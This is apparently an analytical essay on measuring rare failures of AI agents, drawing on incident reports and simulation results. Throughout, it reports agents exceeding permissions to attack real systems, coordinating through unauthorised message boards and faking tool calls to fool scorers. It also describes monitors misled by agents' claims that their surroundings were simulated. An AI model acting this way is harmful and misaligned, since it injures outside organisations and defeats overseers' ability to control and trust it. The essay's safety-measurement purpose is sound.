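The failure was therefore nearly universal in one configuration, and the task was part of that configuration. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also tended to take part more often. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on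 GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Both models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events, but its own chronology makes the combination look less rare. Agents in training built an improvised message board in May, and agents in an ExploitGym run used one in late June while they controlled the server that hosted it. The July board was thus at least the third episode in about two months. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of serious unauthorised communication also rose sharply as training went on.

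The 700 agents' failures were not independent either, because the agents read the same board, took assignments from the same few coordinators and mostly ran on one model. A coordinated attack therefore counts as one failed run of the whole population, and the rate of such attacks is their number divided by the number of comparable launches.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the test set-up. These results are preliminary, and it is unclear how often the reduction is that large. But they suggest that the rate among the July agents is a poor guide to the rate among customers' agents, even on identical tasks.

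### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Each run involved a single agent.

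All six runs took place in environments from the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, and in each of them Claude attacked the same company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The rate of one in 23,500 therefore combines how often an environment was misconfigured with how often Claude attacked a real target once it could. Separating the two would require the number of runs that were online, which the July account doesn't include.

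That count was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subordinate agents. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

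Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than the July rate. Many of the added transcripts presumably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, so they enlarged the denominator without testing for the failure. Claude had not become safer. The larger search is better evidence that Anthropic has not missed many similar incidents than that the probability of failure is low.

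Anthropic simulated some of the unusual conditions to find out how Claude behaves when they arise. One scenario was a hacking exercise that Claude could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. Others were ordinary software tasks that Claude could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in software tasks |
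|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are thousands of times higher than one in 23,500, as expected for a failure that is common in an unusual configuration. They may be too high, because the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Also, whenever Claude did something severely harmful, it had correctly said that some or all of the situation was fake.

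Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions occur in deployment. If they occurred in one run in 10 million, Mythos 5 would take a harmful action in about eight of every 100 million runs a week, and Opus 5 in about three. Safeguards would probably reduce these numbers. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July.

One of those incidents shows why a single run is weak evidence of how likely a behaviour is. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When the company later restarted the model from different points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

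### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and later found that the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

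| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so the test can't show that the other five models behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest is more convincing, but the nine runs are not independent failures. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

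The conditions were again unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The error doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

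None of the three cases gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because all three involved hacking tasks, missing safeguards and a task that was, or seemed, impossible to complete as intended.

### Rates from everyday work

A few published rates come from routine traffic. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its employees use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It issued moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and no highest-severity alerts for real conversations.

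If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts came from at most one run in 20,000. The rule of three puts the rate of highest-severity alerts below about 1.5 × 10^-7 per run, provided the runs are independent. This is one of the tightest published limits for agents at work, but it applies only to alerts in the kind of work that OpenAI monitored. Agents in OpenAI's training runs built their first message board two months later.

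Anthropic reported that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a graphical interface. Some of those tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, so this failure also clustered where the agent could not succeed honestly.

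Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT remains the most detailed source on conversations with customers, but the failures it measured are common enough to count easily. An operator looking for a failure with a probability of 10^-9 has to recognise a handful of cases among billions of runs.

### Failures that nobody notices

The first obstacle is noticing the failure. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had detected the break-in. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI discovered its case because one agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm. AISI read through the other runs only after that. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might have escaped attention.

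Searching every transcript is possible only if machines do most of the reading. In Anthropic's large search, a filter looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them, so Claude reviewed them. The filter can't find harm that leaves no signs of internet access, and Claude's review depends on a model's judgement of other models.

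Anthropic tested that kind of judgement on the known incidents. In the worst case, a monitor that reads agents' reasoning along with their actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Such misses don't average out over a larger sample, because the same reasoning misleads both the agent and the monitor.

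With two independent ways of finding failures, one can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose a monitor finds 900 incidents, staff separately report 40, and 36 of those 40 are among the 900. The monitor then seems to catch 90% of incidents, which implies about 1,000 in total. This calculation assumes that failures people struggle to notice are no harder for the monitor to detect. According to OpenAI, its monitor for coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, which would imply under this assumption that it misses very little. But subtle failures are probably hard for both employees and the monitor to detect, and the estimate leaves them out.

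Agents can also alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found tool calls that the agents had faked in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In these cases, the transcript showed one command while another ran. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests aimed at an automated scorer, not at human readers. The investigators say they can't rule out more careful fakes, which would have been harder to find. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material.

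### What developers choose to publish

Outsiders see only the failures that a developer looks for, finds and decides to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents within weeks of one another, but Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's announcement, and the incidents it found dated back as far as January. The timing of the disclosures therefore partly reflects when the searches took place, rather than a sudden deterioration in the agents' behavior. A developer that has never searched has nothing to disclose, so its record looks better than that of one that searched thoroughly.

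Independent investigators must work within limits the developer accepts. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts and reported that OpenAI had removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the period they examined, and the agreed questions did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Their report describes in detail what 1,200 agents did in one week, but it cannot show how often such weeks occur. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should add, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

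Models may change before a rare failure can be counted. In Anthropic's simulations, the rate of severe harm was 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. On the software tasks, the rate fell from 59% to zero. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst model on the software tasks but fairly ordinary in the hacking exercise, so a model's record on one failure doesn't predict its record on another. An operator that replaces its model every few months has to start counting again each time, and a smaller service may never run one model long enough to measure a failure with a probability of 10^-9.

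The interpretation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. A tally of alignment failures would have grown by three without any new incident.

### Warnings before the harm

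Observation measures a failure only after the failure has happened to someone. Less serious events can give a warning, if people recognise them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the signs that OpenAI missed, and the company's technical report dates them:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
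- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

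OpenAI therefore had about six and a half weeks of near misses before the attack began. Counting message boards would have been far more informative than counting attacks, because there were none until July. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, but at the time the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance, and a large developer has many other anomalies to investigate.

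### Releasing in stages

If some failures appear only in use, a staged release can reveal them while few people are exposed. The developer gives a system to a small group, watches for a while and then enlarges the group. OpenAI made the idea widely known in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, although it staged the size of the model rather than the number of users.

Suppose a service will eventually handle 2.5 billion interactions a day and spends one week at each stage. The third column gives the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p if no failures have been observed so far.

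| Share of traffic | Interactions that week | Limit on p | Chance that a 10^-7 failure has appeared | Chance that a 10^-9 failure has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.75 million | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 17.5 million | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 85% | 2% |
| 1% | 175 million | 1.5 × 10^-8 | Nearly 100% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.75 billion | 1.5 × 10^-9 | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 100% | 17.5 billion | 1.5 × 10^-10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

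A stage with no failures can be followed by one with many, because each stage is ten times as large as the last. A failure rate just at the limit would still produce 27 to 30 failures in the following week. Releasing in stages reduces the number of failures that occur before the developer can react. At full volume, a failure with a probability of 10^-7 happens 250 times a day, so a week's delay in noticing it allows 1,750 cases, compared with about two at the 0.1% stage.

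This gain depends on noticing failures quickly. An eight-week delay, like the one between OpenAI's first warning and its discovery of the attack, would last longer than all five stages. Staging also helps little with irreversible harm, because even one case is too many. The early users also have to resemble the later ones, but developers often begin with trusted customers, who are less likely to send strange or hostile requests.

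Failures that spread between agents are harder to detect in this way. Suppose that at full release each failing agent would trigger two more failures on average (R = 2), that agents choose their contacts at random, and that only the new version is susceptible. When 10% of agents run the new version, only a tenth of their contacts can catch the failure, so R is 0.2 and the average cascade has 1.25 failures, which would not look alarming that week. R passes 1 only when more than half of the agents run the new version, but the next stage is full release, which raises R from 0.2 to 2.

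A developer could instead release the new version to whole companies, or to other groups whose agents deal mostly with each other. R would then be close to its final value from the start, and a runaway cascade would stay largely within one group. But the sample would be much smaller, because each group counts as a single trial. Ten groups without a runaway cascade would show only that the chance per group is below about 26%.
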